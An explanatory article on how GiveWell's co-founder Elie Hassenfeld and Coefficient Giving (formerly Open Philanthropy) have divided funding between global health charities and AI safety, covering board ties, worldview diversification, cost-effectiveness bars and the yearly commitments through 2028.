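# Elie Hassenfeld on how money moves between global health and AI safety philanthropy

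## GiveWell, its largest funder and Hassenfeld's place in both

Elie Hassenfeld is the co-founder and chief executive of GiveWell, an American nonprofit that looks for the charities where a donation does the most good and publishes the research behind its choices. He started it in 2007 with Holden Karnofsky, after several years in the hedge fund industry. According to his biography in GiveWell's *Our People*, he could not find data-driven recommendations for his own giving.

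Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has for years been the largest single funder of the programmes GiveWell recommends. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The same fortune also supports Coefficient Giving's large-scale funding of AI safety, meaning research and policy intended to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes. Coefficient Giving cut its yearly support for GiveWell's recommendations in 2023 and raised it to $1 billion for 2026. Hassenfeld is unusually well placed to know how much, if at all, AI influenced either decision, but he also sits on the funder's board.

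### One organisation becomes two

GiveWell's researchers estimate how much good a programme does per dollar, compare it with the alternatives, and recommend grants to donors large and small. Most of the money goes to health programmes in poor countries, such as malaria nets, vitamin A supplements and vaccination. In *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld*, a 2020 interview, Hassenfeld described the yearly task as finding a better use for the last dollar GiveWell allocates. The staff had begun that year with about 50 opportunities that might qualify, and by March perhaps a handful still looked able to beat the existing top charities. He said he had no interest in diversifying for its own sake. GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million between February 2025 and January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*.

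Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving, its current chief executive, Alexander Berger, started his career as a GiveWell research analyst and co-founded the project in 2011. GiveWell ran it in partnership with Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated on 1 June 2017. GiveWell sold assets and transferred staff to a new company, with the unanimous approval of board members who had no conflict of interest. Karnofsky went on to run Open Philanthropy, which he left in 2024, and Hassenfeld stayed to run GiveWell.

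The two now do different jobs. GiveWell has to persuade strangers, so it publishes its analysis and prefers programmes with a strong record. In October 2023, GiveWell wrote that Open Philanthropy mainly gave away Tuna and Moskovitz's money and more often made speculative grants, hoping that a few would have very large benefits. For example, Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund developing a new vaccine, while GiveWell was more likely to fund rolling out an existing one. The contrast has since softened a little, because Open Philanthropy also advises other donors. When it changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that those donors had given more than $300 million with its advice over the previous two years.

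### Seats on each other's boards

In October 2023, when Berger and Oehlsen announced Open Philanthropy's next round of support for GiveWell, they disclosed that Hassenfeld served on Open Philanthropy's board and Tuna on GiveWell's. The April 2026 version of Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* still lists Hassenfeld on the board that governs its grantmaking staff, which has four members: Tuna (chair), Moskovitz, Berger and Hassenfeld. Hassenfeld is the only one who is neither a donor nor the organisation's chief executive. Tuna was still a GiveWell director in November 2026, alongside Norma Altshuler, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on foreign aid policy, and Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic. GiveWell's chief of staff and chief operating officer had both worked at Open Philanthropy before joining GiveWell.

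According to GiveWell's account of the relationship (2017, last updated December 2025), each organisation decides how to use its own resources, and Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may cover at most 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses. The cap applies to salaries and other running costs, not to the far larger sums that go to recommended programmes.

GiveWell's public *Conflict of Interest Policy for Board Members, Officers, and Key Persons*, adopted in February 2017, requires a director with an interest in a transaction to disclose it in writing, refrain from lobbying for it and leave the discussion except to answer questions. The director's vote does not count. The policy also covers dealings with any entity where the director is an officer, director or employee, so on a plain reading it covers transactions between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, apart from routine or trivial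 ones. The May 2025 version of GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* (2013) includes a commitment by Amodei to stay out of decisions about two grantees whose chief executives help choose part of Anthropic's board. It includes no such commitment by Tuna or Hassenfeld.

GiveWell's policy binds only its own board, however, and the funder's board decides how much to give GiveWell. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving's board approved the original 2026 commitment on 8 December 2025. Neither organisation said in its announcement whether Hassenfeld took part. *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, a survey of charities' practice, found Open Philanthropy's policy on disclosing relationships but not its full conflict of interest policy. Hassenfeld may well leave the room when the board discusses GiveWell, but there is no known public rule on whether he must.

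As one of four members of Coefficient Giving's board, Hassenfeld probably knows much about the funder's plans that outsiders do not, so his account of them is informed but not independent. GiveWell depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose chair sits on the board Hassenfeld answers to, and his own duties to Coefficient Giving may limit what he can say in public. If he does not mention AI when explaining a cut, that is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part.

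### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving supports both bed nets and AI safety because of a policy that Karnofsky named and defended in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). A funder that simply ranked every grant by expected good per dollar would probably not support both, because one would rank far above the other and get all the money. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Examples of such beliefs are that chickens matter morally and that most of the good anyone can do lies in its effect on the distant future, a view close to what philosophers call longtermism.

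Karnofsky began with the case against splitting money between worldviews. At the time, GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to free hens from cages spared some 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life was 25 percent better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who gives hens no moral weight should conclude that they do none. Hardly any view in between makes the two roughly equal, so a donor who only wants to maximise expected good seems bound to put all their money behind the worldview that looks best. Karnofsky accepted that a philanthropist, unlike an investor, has no special reason to fear ending up with nothing.

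His answer depends on two conditions. The first is deep uncertainty. Reasonable people who know the arguments still disagree, and Karnofsky thought the main worldviews had roughly similar expected value. The second is diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much.

Together, these points mean that even someone who only wants to maximise the good done can do better by spreading the money. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one share of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. If ten shares do only twice as much good as one, putting all ten in the best worldview yields 5 × 2 = 10 units, while putting one in each yields 5 + 9 = 14. This result depends on the gap between worldviews being modest. Karnofsky conceded that if one worldview offered opportunities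 orders of magnitude better than the rest, that would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Some longtermists believe that preventing human extinction offers such opportunities.

He also made arguments that do not require comparing worldviews on one scale. One uses the veil of ignorance from philosophy. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that whoever ended up with most of it should put some into each person's cause. On the same guess about returns, the rich person would lose only half of what concentrating the money would have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain a great deal. Another argument is based on option value, since a funder with staff in several fields can change course quickly if its opinions change. Such a funder can also advise donors who don't share its best guess.

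In practice the policy leads to separate budgets. Coefficient Giving has a Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio, for people and animals alive now, and a Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio, which includes AI safety and defence against pandemics. The first portfolio funds GiveWell's recommendations. An AI safety grant does not have to outperform bed nets on a common measure, because the two compete only when the leadership divides the total between portfolios. Karnofsky's essay gives no formula for that division. If the leadership moves money towards catastrophic risks, GiveWell can lose funding even if nobody's assessment of bed nets has changed.

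### The bar and its two units

Funders usually divide money within a portfolio using a cost-effectiveness bar, the lowest estimated good per dollar at which they will still make a grant. In the simplest case, a funder ranks its options from best to worst and funds them in order until the money runs out. The last grant sets the bar. The bar falls when the funder has more money and rises when it has more excellent options. Berger and Oehlsen thought GiveWell came close to this ideal, while their own organisation gave programme staff budgets and a good deal of discretion over how to spend them.

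GiveWell states its bar as a multiple of a benchmark. In October 2023 the bar was "10x cash", meaning that a programme had to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as giving money to people in extreme poverty. The bar was 8x in November 2025 and has been 6x since May 2026. The old benchmark was based on the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that makes such transfers. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) then concluded that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as previously thought. Instead of rescaling all its figures, GiveWell kept the benchmark at about its old value but stopped tying it to GiveDirectly, which is why it dropped the word "cash". The 10x of 2023 and the 6x of 2026 are therefore comparable, and the bar has fallen by about 40 percent. But a 6x programme is only one and a half to two times as cost-effective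 as GiveDirectly's transfers on the newer estimate.

Coefficient Giving uses a different unit. A grant at 1,000x does as much good per dollar as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To bring health into the same unit, the funder values a year of healthy life at $100,000, so the most it will pay for one is $100,000 divided by the bar:

- at 2,000x, $100,000 ÷ 2,000 = $50 for a year of healthy life;
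- at 1,000x, $100,000 ÷ 1,000 = $100.

For income, the funder assumes that a 1 percent raise is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor (economists call this logarithmic utility). For the person on $50,000, 1 percent is $500, so a dollar that raises four people's incomes by 1 percent for a year does $2,000 worth of good, which is again 2,000x. Open Philanthropy's bar was 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022 and slightly over 2,000x in October 2023. In July 2026 the funder lowered it from about 2,000x to about 1,000x (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026), so it will now pay twice as much for the same year of health.

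Converting between the units takes some guesswork. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) equates 9x in GiveWell's units with roughly 2,000x in the funder's, which makes 1,000x about 4.5x. To work out the conversion, researchers from both organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, but the funder's estimates for its own grants, which include many bets on policy and research, were about three times as high as GiveWell's. A 2022 sample had shown a gap of only 27 percent. The funder gave both sides' views equal weight and raised its correction factor from 1.18 to 1.6. It also puts more weight on health than GiveWell does, and it had come to think that health made up 77 percent of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, rather than the half it had previously assumed.

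Together these revisions made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 percent better in the funder's units. An unchanged programme at 9x would have counted as only about 1,400x under the earlier conversion. The funder warned against taking the estimates literally, and GiveWell gives such comparisons even less weight.

### The commitments since 2020

The funder's support for GiveWell's recommendations has varied widely. GiveWell (2021) recorded a budget of $100 million for 2020. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced that the funder would triple that amount and tentatively planned to give $500 million in each of the next two years, but neither year reached that level. Reid (2026) announced the latest and largest commitment on 30 November 2026 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

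| Years covered | Commitment | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $100 million | $70 million for November 2020, $30 million held for allocation by the end of January 2021 | GiveWell |
| 2021 | $300 million | Part held back for later grants | Berger |
| 2022 | $350 million | Tentative plan had been $500 million | Berger and Oehlsen |
| 2023 to 2025 | $300 million in total | $100 million a year on average | Berger and Oehlsen |
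| 2026 | $175 million, raised to $1 billion | First figure December 2025, second July 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| 2027 and 2028 | $3.5 billion in total | $1.5 billion for core grantmaking in 2027; $2 billion for malaria across both years | Reid |

Spending has lagged behind these commitments. By the end of November 2026, the funder had paid for 30 grants that GiveWell recommended that year, worth about $373 million, against a commitment of $1 billion. Until now the funder has made the grants itself on GiveWell's advice, but it will give the $2 billion for malaria to GiveWell, which will make the grants, some of them through a partnership with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes.

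## What Hassenfeld has said in interviews and at events

When Hassenfeld explained GiveWell's finances in talks and interviews between 2021 and 2025, he cited financial markets, the number of good programmes his researchers could find and, in 2025, American aid cuts. He did not mention AI safety funding as a cause. He once mentioned a donor's preference for the long-term future, but he was referring to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, not Open Philanthropy.

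### From surplus to shortage

At the end of 2021 GiveWell had more money than it could spend well. Hassenfeld told donors at an online briefing on 9 December (transcript in GiveWell, 2021) that GiveWell now had to find ways to give away $500 million, and perhaps "a billion dollars or more in the next few years". GiveWell was holding back about a fifth of that year's money. He explained that charities need time to hire staff, so paying them sooner would not have sped up their work. GiveWell also wanted to learn from small grants before making large ones. It had stopped funding a scheme that paid people in rural Bangladesh to look for seasonal work in cities, because the scheme did not increase migration when tested at scale. Hassenfeld expected the cost of preventing a death, then about $5,000, to rise to perhaps $6,000 or $8,000 as the cheapest opportunities ran out.

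Within a year the surplus had become a shortage. At a briefing with the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper on 7 December 2022, which GiveWell (2022) also transcribed, Hassenfeld said that about $300 million worth of good programmes would probably go unfunded. He said his researchers had roughly doubled the number of opportunities they could recommend, while falling share and cryptocurrency prices meant that donors would give less than GiveWell had expected. He named Open Philanthropy as the biggest of the large donors behind GiveWell's growth, but did not mention that it had given $150 million less than planned, enough to fill half the gap. His explanation could still be right, since falling share prices could have affected Open Philanthropy too.

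Piper asked whether FTX's collapse the month before had changed GiveWell's projections, and Hassenfeld said it had not. FTX had given GiveWell's top charities $1.5 million early in 2022, less than 1 percent of what GiveWell expected to raise that year, and he said FTX was more interested in longtermism. GiveWell had never counted on FTX's money, so his remark is no evidence that longtermist causes were drawing money away from GiveWell.

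By June 2023, Hassenfeld's two main tasks were fundraising and recruitment. He told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that GiveWell had found "a huge number of outstanding opportunities" and could not pay for them all (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Elie Hassenfeld on two big-picture critiques of GiveWell's approach*). GiveWell was then raising about $600 million a year. He thought this might grow to between $700 million and $900 million over the next few years, or might stagnate, and he attributed the uncertainty to financial markets.

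Six months later his forecast was lower than that pessimistic case. He said at an event in New York on 6 December 2023 that he expected to raise and direct roughly $400 million to $500 million a year (transcript in GiveWell, 2023). Between the two forecasts, Open Philanthropy had announced that it was cutting its support. His interviewer, the journalist Matthew Yglesias, came close to raising this when he asked about the markets and "some of your institutional funders". Hassenfeld gave the forecast without naming a funder or explaining why it had fallen. He mentioned Open Philanthropy only later, in an answer about lobbying, describing it as an offshoot of GiveWell that was now trying to improve government aid.

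He was more open about what the shortage meant. That year GiveWell had turned down malaria, water and vitamin A programmes that it would once have funded, because it expected them to fall below its bar of ten times the benchmark. He said that with far more money, GiveWell might accept programmes at eight or even six times. It has since lowered its bar to eight times, and then to six.

Five days later, at a San Francisco event that GiveWell (2023) transcribed, he mentioned neither Open Philanthropy nor AI. An audience member asked how hard he pushed donors to give more. He said he tried to persuade them to give more to GiveWell, or to programmes chosen by similar methods, but added that "we try not to fight battles we don't think we can win". GiveWell's recommendations accounted for nearly all of some donors' giving, but only a small part of others'.

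### Aid cuts and new money

In *(Approximately) Optimal Philanthropy*, a 2025 episode of the Canadian investing podcast Rational Reminder, Hassenfeld explained why GiveWell has to keep raising money. "We're not an endowed foundation," he said, so donors have to decide each year whether to give again. GiveWell had directed about $395 million in 2024, and he hoped it would direct much more because governments were cutting aid. He described two typical groups of donors, people in finance in New York and people in technology around San Francisco, but did not single out those at AI companies.

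By the end of the year, Hassenfeld was talking mostly about the aid cuts. At the webinar GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), held on 4 December, he said that the US government had been providing about $12 billion a year in health aid, a fifth of the world total, and that he expected it to cut this by about half. The lost $6 billion would be about 24 times the nearly $250 million that GiveWell had granted so far in 2025. GiveWell had directed only about $40 million in response to the cuts, and he stressed how hard it had been to find out where the gaps were. On 16 December, in a podcast episode from GiveWell (2025), he called the cuts by far "the biggest event in our work this year". For health programmes in poor countries, the cuts were certainly much larger than any change in Open Philanthropy's support, although that support could matter more to GiveWell's own budget because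 Open Philanthropy is its largest funder.

Hassenfeld does not appear to have discussed the $1 billion commitment for 2026, the later $3.5 billion or donors from AI companies in any public interview or talk. GiveWell announced the $1 billion commitment in its own name in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It expected its grantmaking to approach or exceed $1 billion that year and was working towards "a future that could be several times that scale". On the same day, Coefficient Giving called its increase a one-off surge. Hassenfeld helps to run both organisations, so his view of how long the money will last would be useful. GiveWell promoted an episode of its podcast in June 2026 in which he talked instead about programmes to raise the incomes of people in extreme poverty.

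### Leaving moral questions to donors

Hassenfeld has repeatedly said that donors who disagree with GiveWell's values should be able to follow their own. In the 2021 briefing he gave the example of a million dollars that could go either to a malaria programme, which would prevent children's deaths, or to very poor people as cash. To choose, GiveWell has to decide how much extra income is as valuable as saving a life. It bases this judgement on academic studies, a survey of people in low-income countries and the opinions of its own donors. Hassenfeld did not claim the answer was correct. "Charity, it's not a math problem," he said, and he encouraged donors with a different moral philosophy to study the research closely enough to make their own choice.

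The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, had argued that GiveWell should judge all programmes by their effect on subjective wellbeing, meaning how people rate their own lives. In the interview with Wiblin, Hassenfeld agreed that wellbeing mattered, but said it was harder to measure than deaths and that some donors might not accept the ratings as a measure of what is good. Ideally, he said, GiveWell would offer suitable programmes to donors who put wellbeing first, held other moral values or weighed income and health differently. "We're not trying to add value by being particularly good philosophically," he said. GiveWell would still need its own view, since some donors give it money to allocate.

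This idea and Coefficient Giving's worldview diversification are both ways of coping with moral disagreement, though Hassenfeld did not compare them himself. Under worldview diversification, the funder's leadership decides how much money each outlook gets. If donors choose, as Hassenfeld would like, the amount depends on how many of them share the outlook and how rich they are. GiveWell does not divide the money it controls between outlooks. In 2022 Hassenfeld described its method as working down what is essentially a ranked list, which requires a single scale, something worldview diversification avoids.

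The choices he wanted to offer also seem narrower than the worldviews in Karnofsky's essay, because his examples were different ways of valuing help to people in poor countries. In 2021 he hoped GiveWell could be a model for separate organisations serving donors with other concerns, and he named Animal Charity Evaluators, which focuses on farm animals. A donor who cares most about AI risk would presumably need a separate organisation too.

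Letting donors choose between causes gives GiveWell a stable income only if no single donor is too large. When thousands of people change their minds about which causes matter most, some of the changes cancel out. But Open Philanthropy committed $350 million for 2022, when GiveWell raised roughly $600 million. One decision about how to divide Open Philanthropy's budget could therefore affect GiveWell more than the choices of most of its other donors combined.

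### Effective altruism and the case for global health

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and AI safety has become one of its main causes. At the New York event, an audience member said the term "effective altruism" had come to cover much that was not central to GiveWell's work, and asked how GiveWell made this clear to donors. Hassenfeld replied that GiveWell was older than the movement and had decided about ten years earlier not to brand itself as part of it. He did not want GiveWell's reputation to depend on "what other people do who associate with a given term".

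Hassenfeld spoke warmly of the effective altruism movement, which had brought GiveWell both donors and critics, including many entrants to a contest to find faults in its cost-effectiveness estimates. He partly rejected the idea that GiveWell's staff were the movement's "good guys", because it made their work sound simpler than it was. Neither he nor the questioner mentioned AI.

On Rational Reminder, he said this separate identity had helped protect GiveWell when FTX collapsed. GiveWell returned $1.5 million to the bankruptcy estate, the amount it had passed on from FTX. He was less sure about the indirect damage, since the ideas GiveWell shares with the movement had become less popular. "What was a tailwind may have become a headwind," he said, though he could not tell how much the change had affected donations.

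Hassenfeld's distance from effective altruism is mostly a matter of branding. When he spoke at an effective altruism event in 2020, the biography published with *Q&A with Elie Hassenfeld* listed him as chair of the movement's Global Health and Development Fund and as someone who helped set Open Philanthropy's strategy and oversee its work.

Hassenfeld did not explain in any of these remarks why he stayed with global health when Karnofsky went on to run a funder of AI safety. But he gave general reasons for GiveWell's approach that would tend to keep it away from such causes. In the 2022 briefing, Piper asked whether climate change, migration and new technology might alter GiveWell's priorities over ten years. Hassenfeld said that "we don't really know" what is coming, so GiveWell mostly looks at shorter-term effects that it can measure. In New York he said that GiveWell prefers grants with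 some form of feedback loop, so it can learn fairly soon whether it decided well. He called this "clearly a weakness" compared with an ideal GiveWell that could measure everything.

Grants to prevent an AI catastrophe would often fail that test, because if no catastrophe happens, it is hard to know whether the grant helped. This is an inference from his reasoning in answer to a question about climate change and large-scale reform.

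He also told Wiblin that he was "very suspicious of philosophising" to a highly counterintuitive conclusion and then acting on it. He was discussing whether it is worth less to save the lives of people who rate their lives poorly, not longtermism, though some people would say the same of longtermism. He added that GiveWell should stay open to conclusions that seem strange at first. The comparison that originally led GiveWell to work overseas didn't involve AI either. As he recalled on Rational Reminder, a few thousand dollars could prevent a young child's death abroad, while a New York charter school cost $1,000 to $2,000 per pupil per year.

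### How far the interviews can be trusted

Hassenfeld made many of these remarks to donors, which gave him a reason to stress unmet need. But in 2021 he told donors that GiveWell was holding money back, so he does not simply say whatever would raise the most money. His remarks are good evidence of what he emphasises and how he justifies GiveWell's choices in public.

His silence about AI is harder to interpret, partly because hardly anyone asked him about it. None of the published questions at the December 2022 and December 2023 events was about whether AI safety was taking money from global health. When Piper asked about FTX, he brought up longtermism himself, so he does not avoid the subject altogether. It was also much easier to speak frankly about FTX, which had given GiveWell little and was already bankrupt, than to discuss the motives of his largest funder.

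The funder's board vote on the original commitment for 2026, which GiveWell reported, came four days after the December webinar. Hassenfeld may have known that it was coming, but he could hardly have discussed it in front of more than 200 people. He may have been in a similar position in June 2023, when he told Wiblin that GiveWell's growth might stagnate. Open Philanthropy announced its cut four months later, and neither organisation has said publicly when its board began to discuss the cut or whether AI came up.

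## The funder's stated reasons for cutting and then raising its support

Open Philanthropy did not cite AI when it gave GiveWell less than planned in 2022. In 2023 it named growing opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks as one of several reasons for a much deeper cut. By 2026, under its new name, it was citing progress in AI as a reason to give GiveWell more.

### The market fall of 2022

Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022. When it announced the plan, it said the figure might change if its assets, its bar for funding or its other opportunities changed materially. In July 2022 it settled on $350 million.

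By then a falling stock market had reduced Open Philanthropy's assets by about 40 percent since the end of 2021. Open Philanthropy reasoned that its support for GiveWell should fall by an even larger percentage, which on its own would have cut the $500 million to less than $300 million. The cut was smaller because GiveWell was finding more good programmes than expected. According to *Update on our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommended charities*, the funder had expected GiveWell to find about $430 million worth of programmes at 8x or better that year, and GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million.

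The chief executive gave the same explanation the following May in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, blaming the stock market for the smaller allocation (Berger, 2023). He also reported that longtermist grantmaking had grown in 2022, but did not link that growth to the smaller allocation.

### The higher bar of 2023

The October 2023 commitment cut yearly support by 71 percent, from $350 million to an average of $100 million. Berger and Oehlsen attributed the cut to a rise in the bar for the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio, from 1,100x–1,200x to slightly over 2,000x. They gave three causes for the rise.

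One reason the funder gave was that its assets were still about a third below their level at the end of 2021. Much of the swing in their value came from the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Another reason was a new division of money between the two portfolios. Through 2022, about 70 percent of all funding had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30 percent to longtermist work. Berger explained that a shortage of good opportunities had limited longtermist spending. Longtermist fields could now absorb more money, just as the loss of assets made "tradeoffs much more direct". In autumn 2022 the leadership decided to reconsider the split. Soon afterwards FTX, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, collapsed, and some strong projects in that field suddenly needed money.

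In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said it would try to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided it found enough grants above its funding bar, which it had also raised. It estimated that the supply of such grants had been growing by about 50 percent a year.

The last reason was that GiveWell now had to compete with newer programmes for the global health and wellbeing budget. Since 2019 Open Philanthropy had looked for causes where research or advocacy could multiply the effect of its money, and it had started programmes in South Asian air quality, aid policy, innovation policy and medical research for poor countries.

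### Why GiveWell lost more than other grantees

Raising the cost-effectiveness bar cuts the most funding from a portfolio with many grants just above the old bar. GiveWell can often pay for more nets or vitamin A supplements at only slightly lower cost-effectiveness, whereas in research and advocacy the first grants tend to do much more good than later ones.

In an invented example, two portfolios each contain ten possible grants of $10 million. In the flat portfolio, the grants are worth 2,100x, 2,000x, and so on down to 1,200x. In the steep portfolio, they are worth 9,300x, 8,400x, and so on, also down to 1,200x.

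| Invented portfolio | Spending at a bar of 1,100x | Spending at a bar of 2,000x | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $100 million | $20 million | 80% |
| Steep | $100 million | $90 million | 10% |

Suppose other donors always pay for the flat portfolio's two best grants. The funder then pays for the remaining eight at the lower bar and for none at the higher bar, even though the portfolio still contains two excellent grants.

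This was roughly GiveWell's position, according to Berger and Oehlsen. In April 2023 GiveWell forecast that it would raise a median of $421 million from other donors in 2024, compared with about $117 million five years earlier. Those donors could cover its best grants. In farm animal welfare, by contrast, Open Philanthropy provided so much of the money that excellent grants would often have gone unfunded without it.

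GiveWell's money was also easier to cut because Open Philanthropy had already promised its programme officers about 75 percent of its expected 2024 spending on in-house global health and wellbeing work.

The shape of the returns is only part of the explanation, however. Berger and Oehlsen thought returns in research and advocacy were roughly logarithmic, so doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar. If the in-house programmes had been spending down to a bar of 1,150x, raising it to 2,000x should have reduced their budgets to about 58 percent of the old level. Open Philanthropy instead planned to maintain or increase them. The earlier promises and the newly found opportunities presumably account for much of the difference.

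### How much of GiveWell's money went to AI safety

Open Philanthropy never said how much of the cut was due to catastrophic risks, let alone to AI. That share depends partly on what one compares the cut with.

Compared with 2021, the money appears to have stayed within global health and wellbeing. Berger and Oehlsen expected that portfolio's total spending to be roughly at its 2021 level over the next couple of years. GiveWell's part was falling from $300 million in 2021 to $100 million, its 2020 level. That left room for the portfolio's other programmes to spend about $200 million a year more than in 2021.

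AI safety may well have reduced GiveWell's funding relative to the funder's earlier plans. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledged that the new split gave global health and wellbeing less than they had "internally anticipated". They did not publish the earlier forecast, but the tentative $500 million for 2023 gives a rough starting point. Cutting that by a third, in line with the fall in the funder's assets, would have left about $333 million. The further drop to $100 million reflects GiveWell's flat returns, the new programmes and the shift towards catastrophic risks, in unknown proportions.

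Catastrophic-risk grants also grew too late to have absorbed the money right away. Open Philanthropy wrote that these grants had not "increased much yet" in 2023, when the expansion was mostly hiring. But a funder can reserve money for future grants long before making them.

The big increases in AI safety funding came later. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, and the 2024 figure for GiveWell comes from Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

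| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $87 million | About $100 million (planned yearly average) | $1 billion committed, $373 million paid by late November |

AI safety thus received about twice as much as GiveWell's recommendations in 2024, and probably more than three times as much in 2025. But the funder's total giving also rose by over 50 percent in 2025, to more than $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That is an increase of at least $330 million, while AI safety funding rose by $183 million. The funder therefore did not have to cut other causes to increase AI safety funding that year, although it could have given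 some of the new money to GiveWell. Berger conceded in the letter that "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds" remained.

Outsiders have found the trend hard to measure. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, a compilation of grants by several funders, first concluded that AI and other longtermist priorities were squeezing global health. A revision using better data withdrew some of the original observations and found that GiveWell's grantmaking was holding steady, though not growing as fast as the rest. A commenter calculated from the original data that between 2022 and 2024 global health grants fell by 9 percent and long-term risk grants by 13 percent.

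### A new comparison in December 2025

The first increase, to $175 million for 2026, followed a recovery in Coefficient Giving's assets, which had grown by roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. The funder also noted that GiveWell had raised $307 million from other donors in 2024, well below the forecast of $421 million, so more of GiveWell's good grants needed a funder.

The new conversion between the two organisations' units mattered more. Two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 percent better:

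- The higher correction factor added about 36 percent, since 1.6 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.356.
- The higher estimate of health's share of the benefits added another 6 percent. The funder gives health 25 percent more weight than GiveWell does, so the adjustment rose from 1 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 1.125 to 1 + 0.25 × 0.77 = 1.1925, and 1.1925 ÷ 1.125 = 1.06.

Multiplying the two gives 1.356 × 1.06 ≈ 1.44, so most of the improvement came from the correction factor, which is the less certain of the two. Different researchers made the 2022 and 2025 comparisons, and they looked at different grants, so the funder could not say exactly why the gap between the organisations' estimates had widened. The change mostly reflected GiveWell's doubts about the funder's grants, not a higher opinion of GiveWell's grants.

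The revision weakens the case for so deep a cut in 2023, which depended partly on a comparison that the funder later considered too unfavourable to GiveWell. GiveWell's bar was then 10x, or about 1,500x under the old conversion and 2,200x under the new one. The funder's bar was about 2,100x, so GiveWell's weakest grants would have just cleared it under the new conversion. This would not have justified another $350 million a year, because extra money would have pushed GiveWell towards weaker grants.

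### The much larger increases of 2026

In July 2026 the funder halved its bar to about 1,000x and raised that year's commitment to $1 billion. GiveWell's bar of 6x was equivalent to about 1,300x on the funder's scale, so even its weakest grants were about a third better than the funder now required. The flat returns that had made GiveWell vulnerable in 2023 now helped it, because many more of its grants cleared the lower bar. GiveWell could also spend a large sum without much work from the funder's staff.

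Coefficient Giving said its most important reason for spending faster was that it expected Good Ventures and others to give much more to global health in future. If later donors will fund the best remaining programmes anyway, a dollar does more good now. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums.

The expected money depended on "some extremely volatile assets". The funder did not name them, but Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the forecast as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health and wellbeing. The funder thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to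 be low or zero.

The funder's expectations about AI were also a secondary reason for raising its support. It thought that transformative AI, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive in the coming years. If the world navigated it safely, people could become so much richer that global health charities would have less to do. A fixed global health budget would then do more good if spent sooner. The same expectations were leading the funder to expand its AI safety work. Because its total budget was growing, they could raise spending on both causes.

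In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any equity from its impact investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets.

When Reid announced another $3.5 billion in November, he said the reasoning was largely unchanged. But he now attributed the increase mainly to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster, which had ranked third in July, and he did not mention transformative AI when explaining the increase.

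### Whether GiveWell adds diversification

Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio, disagreed in both December and July about one argument for supporting GiveWell. Berger thought GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants had some extra value because they balanced the funder's riskier bets on policy and research. He considered this a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured those benefits.

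Berger applied Karnofsky's idea within global health, to different attitudes towards evidence. If he is right, GiveWell should receive somewhat more than the bar alone implies. Neither man said how much more, and they agreed on the commitments anyway, so the disagreement probably had little effect on the totals.

### Critics on both sides

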